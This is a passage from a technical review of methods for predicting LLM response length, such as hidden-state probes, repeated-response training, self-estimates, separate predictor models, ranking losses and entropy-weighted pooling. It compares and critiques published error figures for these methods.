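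Random sampling therefore accounts for between 71% and 82% of the probe's error on this dataset. A better prompt-only predictor could still remove between 7.5 and 12.3 tokens of error. Some of that may come from training on squared error, and some from information that is missing from the prompt-end states or that a linear probe can't extract.

Based on the same numbers, even a perfect prompt-only predictor of the length of these answers would have an error of 0.51 to 0.59 times the baseline's. This ratio is approximately √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predicted and actual length, so the prompt accounts for about 65% to 74% of the variance in length. That is close to the result for Qwen3.5-2B, even though the models, problems and methods were different.

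### Training on repeated responses

Most length probes learn from a single response per prompt. If that response happens to be unusually long, the probe learns a misleading value for the prompt. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues' method, ProD, samples 16 responses to every training prompt and builds the label from all of them. The repeated sampling happens only during training, so the served model still runs only once per request.

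Their predictor is an MLP that takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and, like Shahout and colleagues' probe, outputs a probability for each of several length ranges. Suppose that nine of a prompt's 16 responses have between 100 and 199 tokens, five have between 200 and 299, and two have between 300 and 399. A response picked at random would fall outside the median's range in seven cases out of 16. One version of the method, ProD-M, trains the network with the median's range, here 100 to 199, as the only correct answer. The other, ProD-D, trains it to reproduce the whole histogram of 56%, 31% and 13%. Both versions estimate the length in tokens as the median of the predicted distribution, which is the point where the probabilities, added up from the shortest range, reach one half.

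Averaged over the four datasets, the same network trained on single responses had an error of 66.2 tokens for Qwen. ProD-M reduced this to 60.7 and ProD-D to 56.8, which is 14% lower than with single responses. For Llama the errors were 48.1, 45.8 and 44.3, so ProD-D's improvement was 8%. On Llama's MBPP responses, ProD-M was slightly worse than training on single responses. ProD-D's histogram gave the lowest error of the three on every dataset for both models, presumably because it also teaches the network which prompts get responses of widely varying length.

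However, sampling 16 responses per prompt takes 16 times as much computation as sampling one, and that computation could be used for more prompts instead. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the two approaches with the total number of training responses fixed. On LongBench with Qwen, ProD-D trained on three responses to each of about 1,263 prompts had an error of 57.8 tokens, compared with 65.4 for the network trained on one response to each of 3,789 prompts. On the chat prompts, the same change reduced the error only from 130.6 to 128.3, and on GSM8K one response per prompt was best. Repeated sampling is clearly worthwhile when new prompts are scarce, but otherwise its advantage depends on the data.

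Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about median labels. It assumes that the length is a weighted sum of the numbers in the prompt-end state plus random noise, and that the predictor is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The noise must be symmetric around zero, but it may have occasional extreme values and even infinite variance. The theorem gives an upper limit on the distance between the learned estimate and the best linear one. This limit is tighter for prompts whose states resemble those in the training data. The probability that the limit fails includes the term 4N·e^(−r/8), where N is the number of training prompts and r is the number of responses to each. This term shrinks exponentially as r grows.

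The theorem supports the general idea but has limited bearing on the experiments. It assumes symmetric noise, which makes the mean and median coincide, so it excludes the one-sided long tail that is the main reason for preferring the median. The actual predictor is also an MLP that chooses between length ranges. For GSM8K's 7,473 training prompts, the guarantee needs over 100 responses per prompt to hold with 90% probability, but the experiments use 16. With 16, the limit on the probability of failure is about 4,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The case for repeated responses therefore rests on the measured errors.

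### Scoring against the median or against one response

On GSM8K, ProD-D had an error of 30.4 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, while Merzouk and colleagues' probe had an error of 42.3 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. This difference doesn't show that ProD-D is the better predictor, because the two errors are measured against different lengths. Merzouk and colleagues compare each estimate with the length of one sampled response, so their error includes the randomness of that response. Wang and colleagues compare ProD-D's estimates with the median length of 16 responses, which removes most of the randomness.

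Wang and colleagues scored the same network, trained on single responses, against both the median length and the length of a single response. For Qwen on GSM8K, its error was 33.6 tokens against the median and 47.1 against a single response. Averaged over the four datasets, the errors were 66.2 and 80.9. They compare the 80.9 with ProD-M's 60.7 to show that training on single responses makes predictions worse, but 14.8 tokens of that 20.2-token difference come from the change in scoring and only 5.4 from the change in training.

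The choice of target also changes the lowest error a predictor can reach. Against single responses, the lowest possible error is the within-prompt spread. Against the median, a perfect predictor's only error would be the difference between the median of 16 sampled lengths and the true median. That difference is about 0.3 times the spread if the lengths follow a bell curve, and similar if the model has a constant chance of stopping at each token. On GSM8K, the spread is 32.9 tokens, so the lowest possible error against the median is about 10 tokens. ProD-D's error of 30.4 tokens is below the spread but well above that minimum.

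Randomness can explain only a small part of ProD-D's large error on chat prompts, although Wang and colleagues attribute that error to the uncertainty of open-ended conversation. They treat the spread as the level at which most of the remaining error is random. With their scoring, the lowest achievable error for Qwen on the chat prompts would be around 17 tokens, while ProD-D's error was 113.6. Most of ProD-D's error on these prompts therefore comes from mispredicting lengths that the prompt largely determines.

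## Can the model simply be asked, or a second model trained to guess?

Both approaches work to some extent. The prompt can include a request for a length estimate, though small models give poor ones. A second model, usually much smaller than the one that writes the response, can also be trained to predict the length from the prompt's text. A probe on the hidden states of the model that writes the response is worth building only if it is more accurate than both approaches or needs less compute than both.

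### Asking for an estimate

*Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2023) tested seven chat models on 175 instructions, asking them to estimate the length of each response on the first line before writing it. The estimates were in words because the models predicted word counts more reliably than token counts. GPT-4's estimates were off by only 22 words on average.

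However, a model's estimate is in its context while it writes, so it can fit the response to the estimate. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared each estimate with the length of the model's response to the original instruction, without the request for an estimate. The table gives the average errors, measured in words.

| Model | Response written after the estimate | Response to the original instruction |
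|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 100 |
| Claude | 37 | 63 |
| ChatGPT | 51 | 89 |
| Bard | 70 | 130 |
| HuggingChat-30B | 77 | 113 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94 | 92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 123 | 122 |

GPT-4's error was more than four times as large in the second test. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 adjusting its answers to match its estimates. The request itself may also have changed how much GPT-4 wrote. Either way, asking altered the response, which is a serious drawback for a system that should only schedule it. For the two Vicuna models, early open chat models built on LLaMA, the estimates had little effect on the answers, so the errors barely changed. The study has no baseline that always guesses the median length, so we can't tell whether any of these models did better than a fixed guess.

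Small models sometimes failed to do both tasks. When asked to create a fun maths question for children, Vicuna printed "101" and stopped.

### Training the model to answer the question

Asking for the estimate in a separate run keeps it from affecting the response. Vicuna-7B gave poor estimates this way, so Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from Alpaca. They generated four responses to each prompt and trained the model to predict the length of the longest, rounded up to a multiple of 50 tokens. They chose the longest because underestimates did more harm than overestimates in their scheduling system. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so Vicuna could use the added weights to estimate lengths and still write its responses without them.

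Fine-tuning reduced the average error on other Alpaca prompts from 193 to 63 tokens and raised the share of estimates within 100 tokens from 59% to 81%. An MLP on Vicuna's pooled hidden states had a somewhat larger average error of 73 tokens. On a second dataset, of prompts from real users, fine-tuning reduced the error from 358 to 139 tokens. The fine-tuned model was much less accurate on these prompts, which were unlike its training data and had responses that varied more in length.

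Each estimate requires the model to process the prompt an extra time and then write two or three tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that processing an instruction takes about as long as writing one to four tokens. This adds little time to a single request, but a scheduler can't sort a queue until the large model has produced an estimate for every request. Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank*, using a burst of 2,000 LMSYS chat requests to Llama-3-70B. The model's own estimates put the requests in a slightly better order than a small separate predictor did, but the average latency was 0.95 seconds per token, compared with 0.54 with the small predictor.

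### Why self-reports are worse than probes

Dong and colleagues compared models' own estimates of response length with their probes' predictions on UltraChat prompts. They asked chat models to estimate the answer's length in tokens and then answer, and gave base models worked examples with the correct lengths filled in. They compared each estimate with the length of the greedy response the model had written in an earlier run. The base models' estimates had a Spearman correlation near zero with the true lengths. Most chat models' estimates were only slightly better, and all were far worse than the probes' predictions.

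Dong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain more information about the coming response than the model can explicitly access while it writes. This may be true, but the comparison favoured the probes, which had been trained on known response lengths, while the chat models received no examples. Even if a model's states contain a good estimate, the model still has to convert it into a number of tokens, and it may never have been trained to do this.

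Models have trouble stating the length of a text even after it has been written. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and two small Qwen3 models write summaries of 100 to 400 tokens, then showed each model its own summaries and asked how long they were. All three models made larger errors on longer summaries. Llama was much better at counting words than tokens, so Dong and colleagues' choice of tokens as the unit may have made the task harder.

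The length a model is asked for can also influence the length it reports. *LIFEBench* (2025) asked models to write texts of a given length and then report the word count. The reported counts were consistently closer to the requested length than the actual counts were. Some models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported their lengths more accurately than others. A wrong self-report is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about length.

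The fine-tuned model may have learned only which kinds of prompts get long responses, as any other text model could, so its success doesn't prove that it learned to report an internal estimate, either. Zheng and colleagues also trained models to predict the length through a special token instead. Vicuna-7B predicted its own response lengths with an error of 84 tokens. LLaMA-7B, the model that Vicuna was built on, predicted Vicuna's lengths with an error of 81, and the much smaller GPT-2 with an error of 92. Vicuna had no advantage over LLaMA in this test, even though it had written the responses.

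The near-zero correlations also don't extend to larger models. When Fu and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B how long its responses would be, its estimates had a Kendall's tau of 0.51 on ShareGPT and 0.67 on LMSYS. Kendall's tau is the share of request pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, corrected for ties. If the lengths and estimates followed a bell curve, these values would correspond to Spearman correlations of about 0.70 and 0.86. The prompts and datasets differ from those of Dong and colleagues, so model size may not be the only reason for the higher correlations. But self-reports clearly don't always do much worse than probes.

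### A second model that predicts a range

*S³* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a second model to decide how much memory to reserve for each response. This model was DistilBERT, a text model with 66 million parameters, fine-tuned to predict which of ten equal ranges between zero and the maximum length a response would fall into. It takes 3.7 milliseconds per prompt on an A100 GPU, while the main model takes several seconds to write a response. DistilBERT chose the right range for 98.6% of Alpaca prompts, 77.1% of the questions in Google's Natural Questions, and 65.6% of the examples from the Pile, a collection of general text.

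These accuracies are a poor measure of how well the method predicts a served model's response lengths. For Alpaca, Jin and colleagues trained DistilBERT on the lengths of the answers supplied with the dataset, and a different model's answers may have different lengths. High accuracy is also easier to reach when the ranges are wide. If nearly all responses fall in the first range, a predictor that always picks that range will nearly always be right, even though it can't distinguish a 20-token response from a 300-token one.

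In *Efficient Interactive LLM Serving with Proxy Model-based Sequence Length Prediction*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2024) avoided the second problem by setting the class boundaries at percentiles of the observed lengths. With five such classes, a random guess is right 20% of the time. They fine-tuned BERT-base on LMSYS chats with 25 language models, and compared training it to choose a class with training it to predict the number of tokens. Predicting the number with absolute error as the loss worked best, putting 61.5% of responses in the right class, compared with 60.1% for squared error and 59.2% for ordinary classification.

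However, Qiu and colleagues had removed all responses longer than 512 tokens, because the dataset had cut some of them off at random. With those responses included, their best predictor was only 42% accurate. The 61.5% therefore applies to fairly short responses, and longer ones hold up a queue more.

### Predicting only the order

A scheduler that runs the shortest request first only needs to know how the requests rank by length. Suppose requests A, B and C arrive in that order and take 10, 2 and 1 seconds, and the server runs one at a time. If it runs them in order of arrival, they finish after 10, 12 and 13 seconds, an average of 11.7. If it runs the shortest first, C finishes after 1 second, B after 3 and A after 13, an average of 5.7. A predictor that estimated 500, 40 and 3 seconds for A, B and C would be far too high on every request but would produce the same schedule.

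Fu and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict only the order. It is a version of OPT, an open language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters when the served model is Llama-3-8B and 350 million when it is Llama-3-70B. A linear layer on top of OPT turns each prompt into a single score s. The training loss, ListMLE, treats the scores as if someone were drawing requests one at a time, with each remaining request's chance proportional to e^s. For three requests whose correct order is A, B, C, the chance of drawing them in that order is

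P = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)) × e^(s_B) / (e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)).

Training adjusts OPT to maximize this probability. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability is 0.49, and if the scores are reversed, it is 0.02. Adding 100 to all three scores doesn't change the probability, so the scores can't be read as lengths. Fu and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts in batches of 32, and grouped the lengths into 10-token bins so that OPT wouldn't learn from tiny random differences in length.

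They compared this ranker with classifiers that use the same OPT model and ranges of different widths. The table shows the results for Llama-3-70B, where accuracy is the share of responses placed in the right range.

| Method | ShareGPT accuracy | ShareGPT tau | LMSYS accuracy | LMSYS tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal ranges | 85.1% | 0.24 | 96.8% | 0.17 |
| Ranges of 100 tokens | 28.1% | 0.49 | 43.4% | 0.58 |
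| Ranges of 10 tokens | 4.7% | 0.46 | 14.5% | 0.57 |
| Ranges of 1 token | 1.0% | 0.32 | 7.3% | 0.50 |
| Ranker | n/a | 0.54 | n/a | 0.62 |
| Asking Llama-3-70B | n/a | 0.51 | n/a | 0.67 |
| Length of another sampled response | n/a | 0.74 | n/a | 0.84 |

The classifier with ten ranges, Jin and colleagues' design, has by far the highest accuracy but the worst ordering. Ranges of 100 tokens make the classifier much less accurate but bring its ordering close to the ranker's, so the ranker has only a modest advantage over a well-chosen classifier.

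Fu and colleagues call the last row the optimal prediction, but a predictor that gave each prompt's median length could in principle do better, since a single response's length is partly random. The gap between the ranker and the best possible ordering was therefore even larger than the one in the table.

Training a predictor to order requests by response length doesn't guarantee a good schedule. Qiu and colleagues tried one that compares two requests and predicts which will get the longer response. It shortened average completion times by only about 3% compared with running requests in order of arrival, less than a tenth of the improvement from predicting lengths. It isn't clear why it did so badly. Kendall's tau also doesn't show where the ordering mistakes are. Fu and colleagues shuffled either the shortest 70% of requests or the longest 70%. Both orders had a tau of 0.5, but their latencies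 differed by a factor of 1.8.

*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026), which uses the served model's own hidden states instead, objects that separate predictors add overhead and generalise poorly. The overhead is minor for models this small. Fu and colleagues' ranker took less than 2% of the total processing time, and Qiu and colleagues' predictor took 7.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for the response. Poor generalisation is a more serious problem. When Fu and colleagues trained the ranker on LMSYS and tested it on ShareGPT, its tau was 0.40, compared with 0.54 for a ranker trained on ShareGPT. But probes have this problem too, since Dong and colleagues found that their probes were less accurate on a different dataset.

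### Asking a second model

*MAPS* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by asking a second model how many tokens other models will write. The predictor runs on the user's device while the server processes the prompt, so its estimate is usually ready before the response starts. Zhang and colleagues built one predictor from Vicuna-7B and another from Vicuna-160M. For each training prompt, they ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B at four temperatures each and used the longest of the eight responses as the target. They fine-tuned both predictors with LoRA on 10,000 Alpaca prompts and tested them on another 10,000.

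| Predictor | MAE in tokens | Within 50 tokens | Within 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS, Vicuna-7B | 56 | 58% | 85% |
| MAPS, Vicuna-160M | 92.2 | 45% | 65% |
| Zheng and colleagues' method, Vicuna-7B | 63 | 56% | 81% |
| Jin and colleagues' method, DistilBERT | 71 | 48% | 64% |

As in the 2023 study, most of the accuracy came from fine-tuning. Without it, only 42% of Vicuna-7B's estimates were within 100 tokens of the actual length, and some errors reached the cut-off of 2,048 tokens. No error exceeded 500 tokens after fine-tuning. These figures don't include the safety margin that MAPS adds to the estimates before using them.

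The comparison with the older methods is less informative than it looks. The figures for Zheng and colleagues' method are identical to those published in 2023, when the target was the longest of four responses from Vicuna. If Zhang and colleagues copied them, the 7-token difference compares errors on two different targets. Zhang and colleagues did retrain DistilBERT, but they used the upper end of its predicted range as the estimate, which may have increased its error. Even so, DistilBERT had a lower average error than Vicuna-160M, which has more than twice as many parameters.

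## How are hidden states best turned into a length estimate?

A small network given the hidden state of the last prompt token, taken from a middle or later layer, predicts response length about as well as most of the alternatives. Researchers have tried to improve on this design by combining several layers or tokens, changing what the network outputs, or using a larger network. Some of these changes reduce the error, but the published comparisons conflict, and for one method they give opposite results.

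### Which layer

Each layer adds the result of its own computation to the hidden state, so later states can contain more information. But the last layers also have to predict the next token, which could make information about the rest of the response harder to extract. Four studies that compared layers differ on which layers give the best estimates.

| Study | Model and prompts | Target | Result |
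|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, general requests | Total length | Middle layers best |
| Shahout and colleagues | Llama-3-8B (32 layers), Alpaca | Remaining length | Layers 10 to 15 best |
| *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* | Qwen2.5-0.5B (24 layers), GSM8K | Total length | Layer 12 best of five, final layer 5% worse |
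| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Remaining length | Error levels off in the upper third |

Merzouk and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer. The error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the model, and settled at around 80 tokens in the upper third. They also probed the vectors that enter the first layer, which depend only on the current token. The error there was far larger than with all layers, so the probes weren't relying on the current token alone.

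Dong et al. and Shahout et al. used MLP probes, which can perform some of the computation needed to extract the length. That may be why linear probes seem to work better on later layers, as Sheng et al. also found with reasoning models. However, the studies also used different models, prompts and targets, so the type of probe is only one possible explanation.

The choice between a middle layer and the last one probably matters little. In the test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the mean absolute error was 85.9 tokens at layer 1, 81.3 at layer 8, 70.3 at layer 12, 70.8 at layer 16 and 73.9 at layer 24, the final layer. Root mean squared error gives large errors more weight, and by that measure the final layer was slightly better than layer 12 (93.0 against 93.5), but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

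Combining layers helps. Merzouk and colleagues' probe on all layers at once had a lower error than any of their single-layer probes. However, such a probe takes a much larger input and can't produce an estimate until the last layer has finished. Shahout and colleagues use only layer 11, so a CPU can compute the estimate while the GPU is still working on the layers above it.

### Which tokens

A prompt has one hidden state per token in each layer, but a probe needs an input of fixed size. The obvious choice is the last token's state, because the causal mask prevents earlier states from reflecting the whole prompt. For their estimate from the prompt, Shahout and colleagues instead average the states of all prompt tokens. In a 1,000-token prompt, this gives the last state only 0.1% of the weight, but the other states may contain details that it lacks.

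*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* proposes a weighted average called EGTP (entropy-guided token pooling). Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero when the model is sure and highest when every token is equally likely. If P_i(v) is the probability of token v at position i, and h_i is the hidden state there, then the entropy H_i, the weight w_i and the combined vector h are

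H_i = −Σ_v P_i(v) log P_i(v)

w_i = e^(H_i) / Σ_j e^(H_j)

h = Σ_i w_i h_i.

Suppose the prompt is "Write a poem", with one token per word and invented entropies of 3, 4 and 2. The exponentials are 20.1, 54.6 and 7.4, so the weights are 24%, 67% and 9%. A plain average would give each word a third of the weight, and using only the last token would give "poem" all of it.

This example also shows a possible weakness. The state at "a" is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for a poem or a novel, so only 9% of the combined vector comes from a state that reflects the whole request. The weights also grow exponentially with entropy, so they can become very uneven. One token with an entropy of 8 counts as much as 403 tokens with an entropy of 2.

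The evidence for weighting by entropy comes from EGTP's experiment with BERT on 10,000 samples from LMSYS. The experiment measured how strongly the error of a length prediction responded to small changes in each token's state, and took this as the token's importance. Importance had a correlation of 0.45 with the token's entropy, so entropy accounted for about 20% of the variation in importance. That correlation is modest, but the use of BERT is a bigger problem. BERT has no causal mask, so each of its states can draw on the whole text, and an uncertain token near the start can be as informative as one at the end. In Llama and Qwen, each state can draw only on the text up to that token, so the correlation may not hold for them.

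EGTP's developers also built a benchmark, ForeLen, with three scenarios. The first uses long documents from LongBench and ZeroSCROLLS, though no prompt in the benchmark exceeds 8,000 characters. The second uses instructions from IFEval, which the models answer after writing out their reasoning. The third uses mathematics, science and programming problems, with four responses to each prompt sampled during reinforcement learning. The third scenario contains 93% of the 23,556 prompts, but the averages give each scenario equal weight, so the second scenario's 110 test prompts count as much as the third's 4,381.

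On Qwen2.5-7B, the developers compared four ways of combining the tokens' hidden states. Max pooling takes the largest value across all tokens for each dimension of the hidden state.

| Method | Reasoning | Long documents | Reinforcement learning | Average MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-weighted average | 133.6 | 81.6 | 95.2 | 103.5 |
| Max pooling | 137.9 | 122.7 | 98.5 | 119.7 |
| Last token | 139.1 | 135.4 | 105.4 | 126.6 |
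| Plain average | 142.4 | 173.9 | 149.9 | 155.4 |

Entropy weighting (EGTP) had the lowest error in every scenario, but most of its advantage over the last token came from the long documents, and some of these figures are doubtful. A separate test of loss functions gives EGTP an error of 139.1 ± 5.1 on reasoning with the same model, which is no better than the last token. For the long documents, the appendix lists errors of 115.0 on LongBench and 93.4 on ZeroSCROLLS. The combined error should lie between these, at about 104, but the table lists 81.6. An error of 104 would make the advantage smaller, though still well below the last token's 135.4.

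Entropy weighting also needs the model's next-token probabilities at every position in the prompt, while generating a response requires them only at the last one. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 520 million extra multiplications per prompt token, or 6 to 7% of what the 8-billion-parameter model already does. The reported 0.67 milliseconds is for the prediction module alone and may not include this step.

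### What the probe outputs

The simplest approach is to predict the length itself, as Merzouk and colleagues' linear probes do. Training with squared error makes long responses dominate the loss. A guess of 500 tokens for a 1,000-token response adds 100 times as much to the loss as a guess of 50 for a 100-token response, although both guesses are half the true length.

Predicting the logarithm of the length penalizes these two mistakes equally. Wen and colleagues train their predictor on log(1 + length), where the 1 keeps the logarithm defined when no tokens remain. Using the logarithm also makes the estimates less sensitive to rare long responses. For five responses of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 620 tokens, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 137, much closer to the median of 100 than to the mean of 200. Guessing 137 for all five gives an average error of about 130 tokens,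 which is more than guessing the median would give but less than guessing the mean would.

A classifier outputs a probability p_i for each of several length ranges. Shahout and colleagues convert the ten probabilities from their probe into a length by taking the expected value,

estimate = Σ_i p_i m_i,

where m_i is the middle of range i. If the probe gives 60% to the second range, centred on 76.8 tokens, and 40% to the third, centred on 128, the estimate is about 97. The estimates can therefore be finer than the ranges, but they can't exceed 486.4, the middle of the last range.

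Ordinary classification training ignores how far apart the ranges are. If the first range is correct, giving 30% to the second costs as much as giving 30% to the tenth. EGTP therefore uses soft labels, which also give some credit to nearby ranges. If the true length is in range i, the label for range j is

p_j = e^(−|j−i|) / Σ_k e^(−|k−i|).

If there are five ranges and the true length is in the third, the labels are 7%, 18%, 50%, 18% and 7%. Unlike the measured histograms in ProD-D, these labels have the same shape for every prompt, so they don't reflect how much the responses to a particular prompt vary. They also introduce a bias in the first and last ranges. For a length in the first range, the labels are 64%, 23%, 9%, 3% and 1%. If each range is 100 tokens wide, the expected value of these labels is about 105 tokens, although the middle of the first range is 50.

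EGTP's training loss partly corrects for this by adding the squared error of the expected value:

loss = λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × squared error.

On LMSYS, training EGTP with squared error alone (λ = 0) gave an MAE of about 83 tokens, classification alone (λ = 1) about 70, and λ = 0.99 about 68. Most of the improvement over squared error alone comes from classification. The EGTP paper attributes the poor result for squared error to its scale, since its values are typically about a hundred times larger than those of the classification loss.

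They also compared the soft labels with log-length regression on Qwen2.5-7B. The errors were nearly equal on reasoning (139.1 and 136.1 tokens), but soft labels had much lower errors on long documents (83.7 against 135.7) and on the reinforcement-learning data (92.8 against 208.0). Wen and colleagues, however, found that regression on log length consistently did better than classification into ranges with their predictor. Qiu and colleagues' comparison with BERT also slightly favoured regression, provided that the loss was absolute error. These results don't support a general preference for either format. The 115-token gap on the reinforcement-learning data is so large that I suspect the training settings more than the use of logarithms.

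A probe that outputs a probability for each range of lengths needs a rule for converting those probabilities into one number. Earlier methods typically take the expected value or the middle of the most probable range, while Wang and colleagues take the median. If the probabilities are 9/16 for 100 to 199 tokens, 5/16 for 200 to 299, and 2/16 for 300 to 399, the expected value is about 206 and the median about 189. The median is the better choice under absolute error, but the gain may be small. Wang and colleagues also ran a version of Shahout and colleagues' probe on the last token, and its design is almost the same as ProD-M's apart from this conversion and the choice of ranges. ProD-M's average error was 60.7 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and 45.8 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 64.2 and 49.1 for the other probe.

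### Using a draft model as the predictor

Some serving systems already run a small second network, called a draft model, that takes the main model's hidden states as input. They use it for speculative decoding, a way of producing several tokens per run of the main model. The draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one run and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If the draft is "the cat sat on" and the main model would have produced "the cat sat down", the system keeps "the cat sat".

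Wen and colleagues built a length predictor, OUTLETS, on the draft model of a speculative decoding method called EAGLE-3. It works in three steps.

1. It takes hidden states from layer 2, the middle layer and layer N − 2 of a model with N layers. In a 32-layer model these are layers 2, 16 and 30. It joins the three vectors and multiplies them by a learned matrix to produce one vector per token.
2. A small Transformer decoder, the draft decoder, processes these vectors. Its attention can combine information from different positions, so training determines how much each token counts.
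3. Two outputs use the decoder's state. One gives the probabilities for the next draft token, and the other, an MLP, gives the log length.

Wen and colleagues train both outputs together with the loss

L = L_draft + 0.1 L_length + 0.00001 ‖θ‖².

L_draft measures how much the draft model's token probabilities differ from the main model's, L_length is the squared error of the log length, and the last term discourages large weights in the MLP. Training updates the draft decoder but leaves the main model frozen, so OUTLETS is much larger than a typical probe. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the draft network has 72.3 million parameters and the length MLP has 2.6 million. The total of 74.9 million is more than DistilBERT's 66 million.

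The table gives the MAE, in tokens, of predictions from the prompt. The MLP probe uses the main model's frozen states, while BERT and OPT are separate models that receive only the prompt's text. Wen and colleagues removed all responses longer than 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Dataset | Mean length | OUTLETS | MLP probe | BERT | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | ShareGPT | 324.4 | 100.1 | 109.5 | 128.6 | 130.6 |
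| Llama-3.2-1B | Alpaca | 237.6 | 53.4 | 56.9 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | LMSYS | 246.6 | 69.6 | 73.6 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ShareGPT | 355.9 | 80.6 | 84.9 | 132.8 | 135.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 250.3 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 102.9 | 112.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LMSYS | 257.6 | 70.6 | 92.4 | 126.7 | 144.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ShareGPT | 1,053.9 | 186.7 | 210.8 | 262.2 | 255.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alpaca | 725.9 | 172.1 | 189.0 | 200.0 | 201.8 |
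| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LMSYS | 791.7 | 166.8 | 189.1 | 224.4 | 229.4 |

OUTLETS had the lowest error in all nine cases, between 2% and 24% below the MLP probe's. But in eight of the nine, switching from the better text model to the MLP probe reduced the error more than switching from the MLP probe to OUTLETS, so access to the hidden states generally mattered more than the size of the network that processed them. OUTLETS's large improvement over the MLP probe for Llama-3.1-8B on LMSYS is hard to attribute to the 656,000 training examples, because the improvement was only 5% for the smaller Llama, which had even more examples.

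Wen and colleagues argue that a draft model's states suit this task because its training makes it look beyond the next token. But one of their tests counts against this explanation, because learning to draft added little accuracy. They trained the same network on length alone, without the drafting task, and its errors when predicting from just the prompt were within 5% of those of OUTLETS in all nine cases. OUTLETS did better in five cases, the length-only network did better in two, and they tied in two.

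The decoder itself seems to matter more. Removing it increased the error more than removing any other component, including the combination of three layers. This fits the idea that a trainable network with attention can extract more information than an MLP can from a single state, whether or not the network also drafts tokens. OUTLETS is practical for a system with speculative decoding because the system already does most of the computation. Adding the length task didn't noticeably reduce the share of draft tokens that the main model accepted. A system without speculative decoding would have to run the whole draft network just to predict lengths, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a lighter predictor may then be preferable.

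They also trained OUTLETS only on LMSYS chats and tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses to GSM8K and to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The errors were 398 and 507 tokens, or 25% and 22% of the mean length. These percentages make the result look better than it is, because always guessing the median would give errors of only about 600 and 660 tokens if the lengths followed a bell curve. OUTLETS would then reduce the error by roughly a third on GSM8K and a quarter on HumanEval. That is still useful on tasks absent from the training data, but the test did not include a simpler probe for comparison.

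### Opposite results for entropy weighting

Wang and colleagues reimplemented EGTP as a baseline for their own method and found that it did much worse than a probe on the last token. The next table shows the average errors that they and EGTP's developers reported for Qwen2.5-7B. The two tests used different prompts, and Wang and colleagues scored predictions against the median of 16 responses, so only the order within each column can be compared between the tests.

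| Prompt states used | EGTP's developers | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-weighted average | 103.5 | 113.2 |
| Last token | 126.6 | 64.2 |
| Plain average | 155.4 | 76.2 |

Wang and colleagues report that the entropy weights in their implementation tended to concentrate on a few early tokens, whose states may not reflect the full prompt. This explanation is plausible and matches the weakness in the "Write a poem" example.

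It may not be the whole explanation, though. About three quarters of the gap between EGTP and the last token comes from chat prompts, where EGTP's error was 276.3 tokens. Always guessing the median length of the training data gave a lower error, 264.9, so EGTP may have been badly fitted. For these prompts, Wang and colleagues searched λ values between 0.5 and 0.95 and chose 0.55, whereas 0.99 worked best on LMSYS in EGTP's original test. But the difference in error between the best and worst λ in that test was only about 15 tokens, far less than the 149 that separate EGTP from the last token here.

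The description of EGTP can also be implemented in more than one way. The text mentions a temperature that controls how uneven the weights are, but the formula doesn't include one. The formula also conditions each token's entropy on the tokens before it, while the text describes uncertainty about the next token, so the two versions assign the weights one position apart.

The amount of training data could also matter, because a combined vector might be easier to learn from when examples are scarce. Wang and colleagues trained on about 3,800 LongBench prompts, while ForeLen has 330. On LongBench, they found that EGTP did better than the plain average for both of their models, but worse than the last token. Training EGTP and the last-token method on the same prompts, at several dataset sizes, would test this explanation.

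*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* claims that EGTP does better than every rival on every model and scenario, but its main table contradicts this. On reasoning prompts, TRAIL, the method from Shahout and colleagues, had an error of 132.2 tokens for Qwen2.5-3B and 124.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 139.0 and 133.6 for EGTP. The appendix instead lists EGTP's errors as 111.2 and 119.6, which would put it ahead on both models, but has TRAIL ahead for Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 138.0 to 146.5. On responses from a reasoning model based on Llama-8B, the two methods were nearly equal, at 45.9 for EGTP and 46.9 for TRAIL.

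It is also unclear whether the baseline was really TRAIL. The EGTP paper describes the baseline as an MLP on the model's internal states, but treats it in the overhead analysis as an external model that takes up 268 MB of memory. An MLP with 2.1 million parameters needs about 8 MB at four bytes per parameter, while DistilBERT needs about 264 MB. TRAIL does use a BERT model to order new requests, so the measurement may include that model. If the accuracy figures came from it too, they would be weak evidence of how well probes work.

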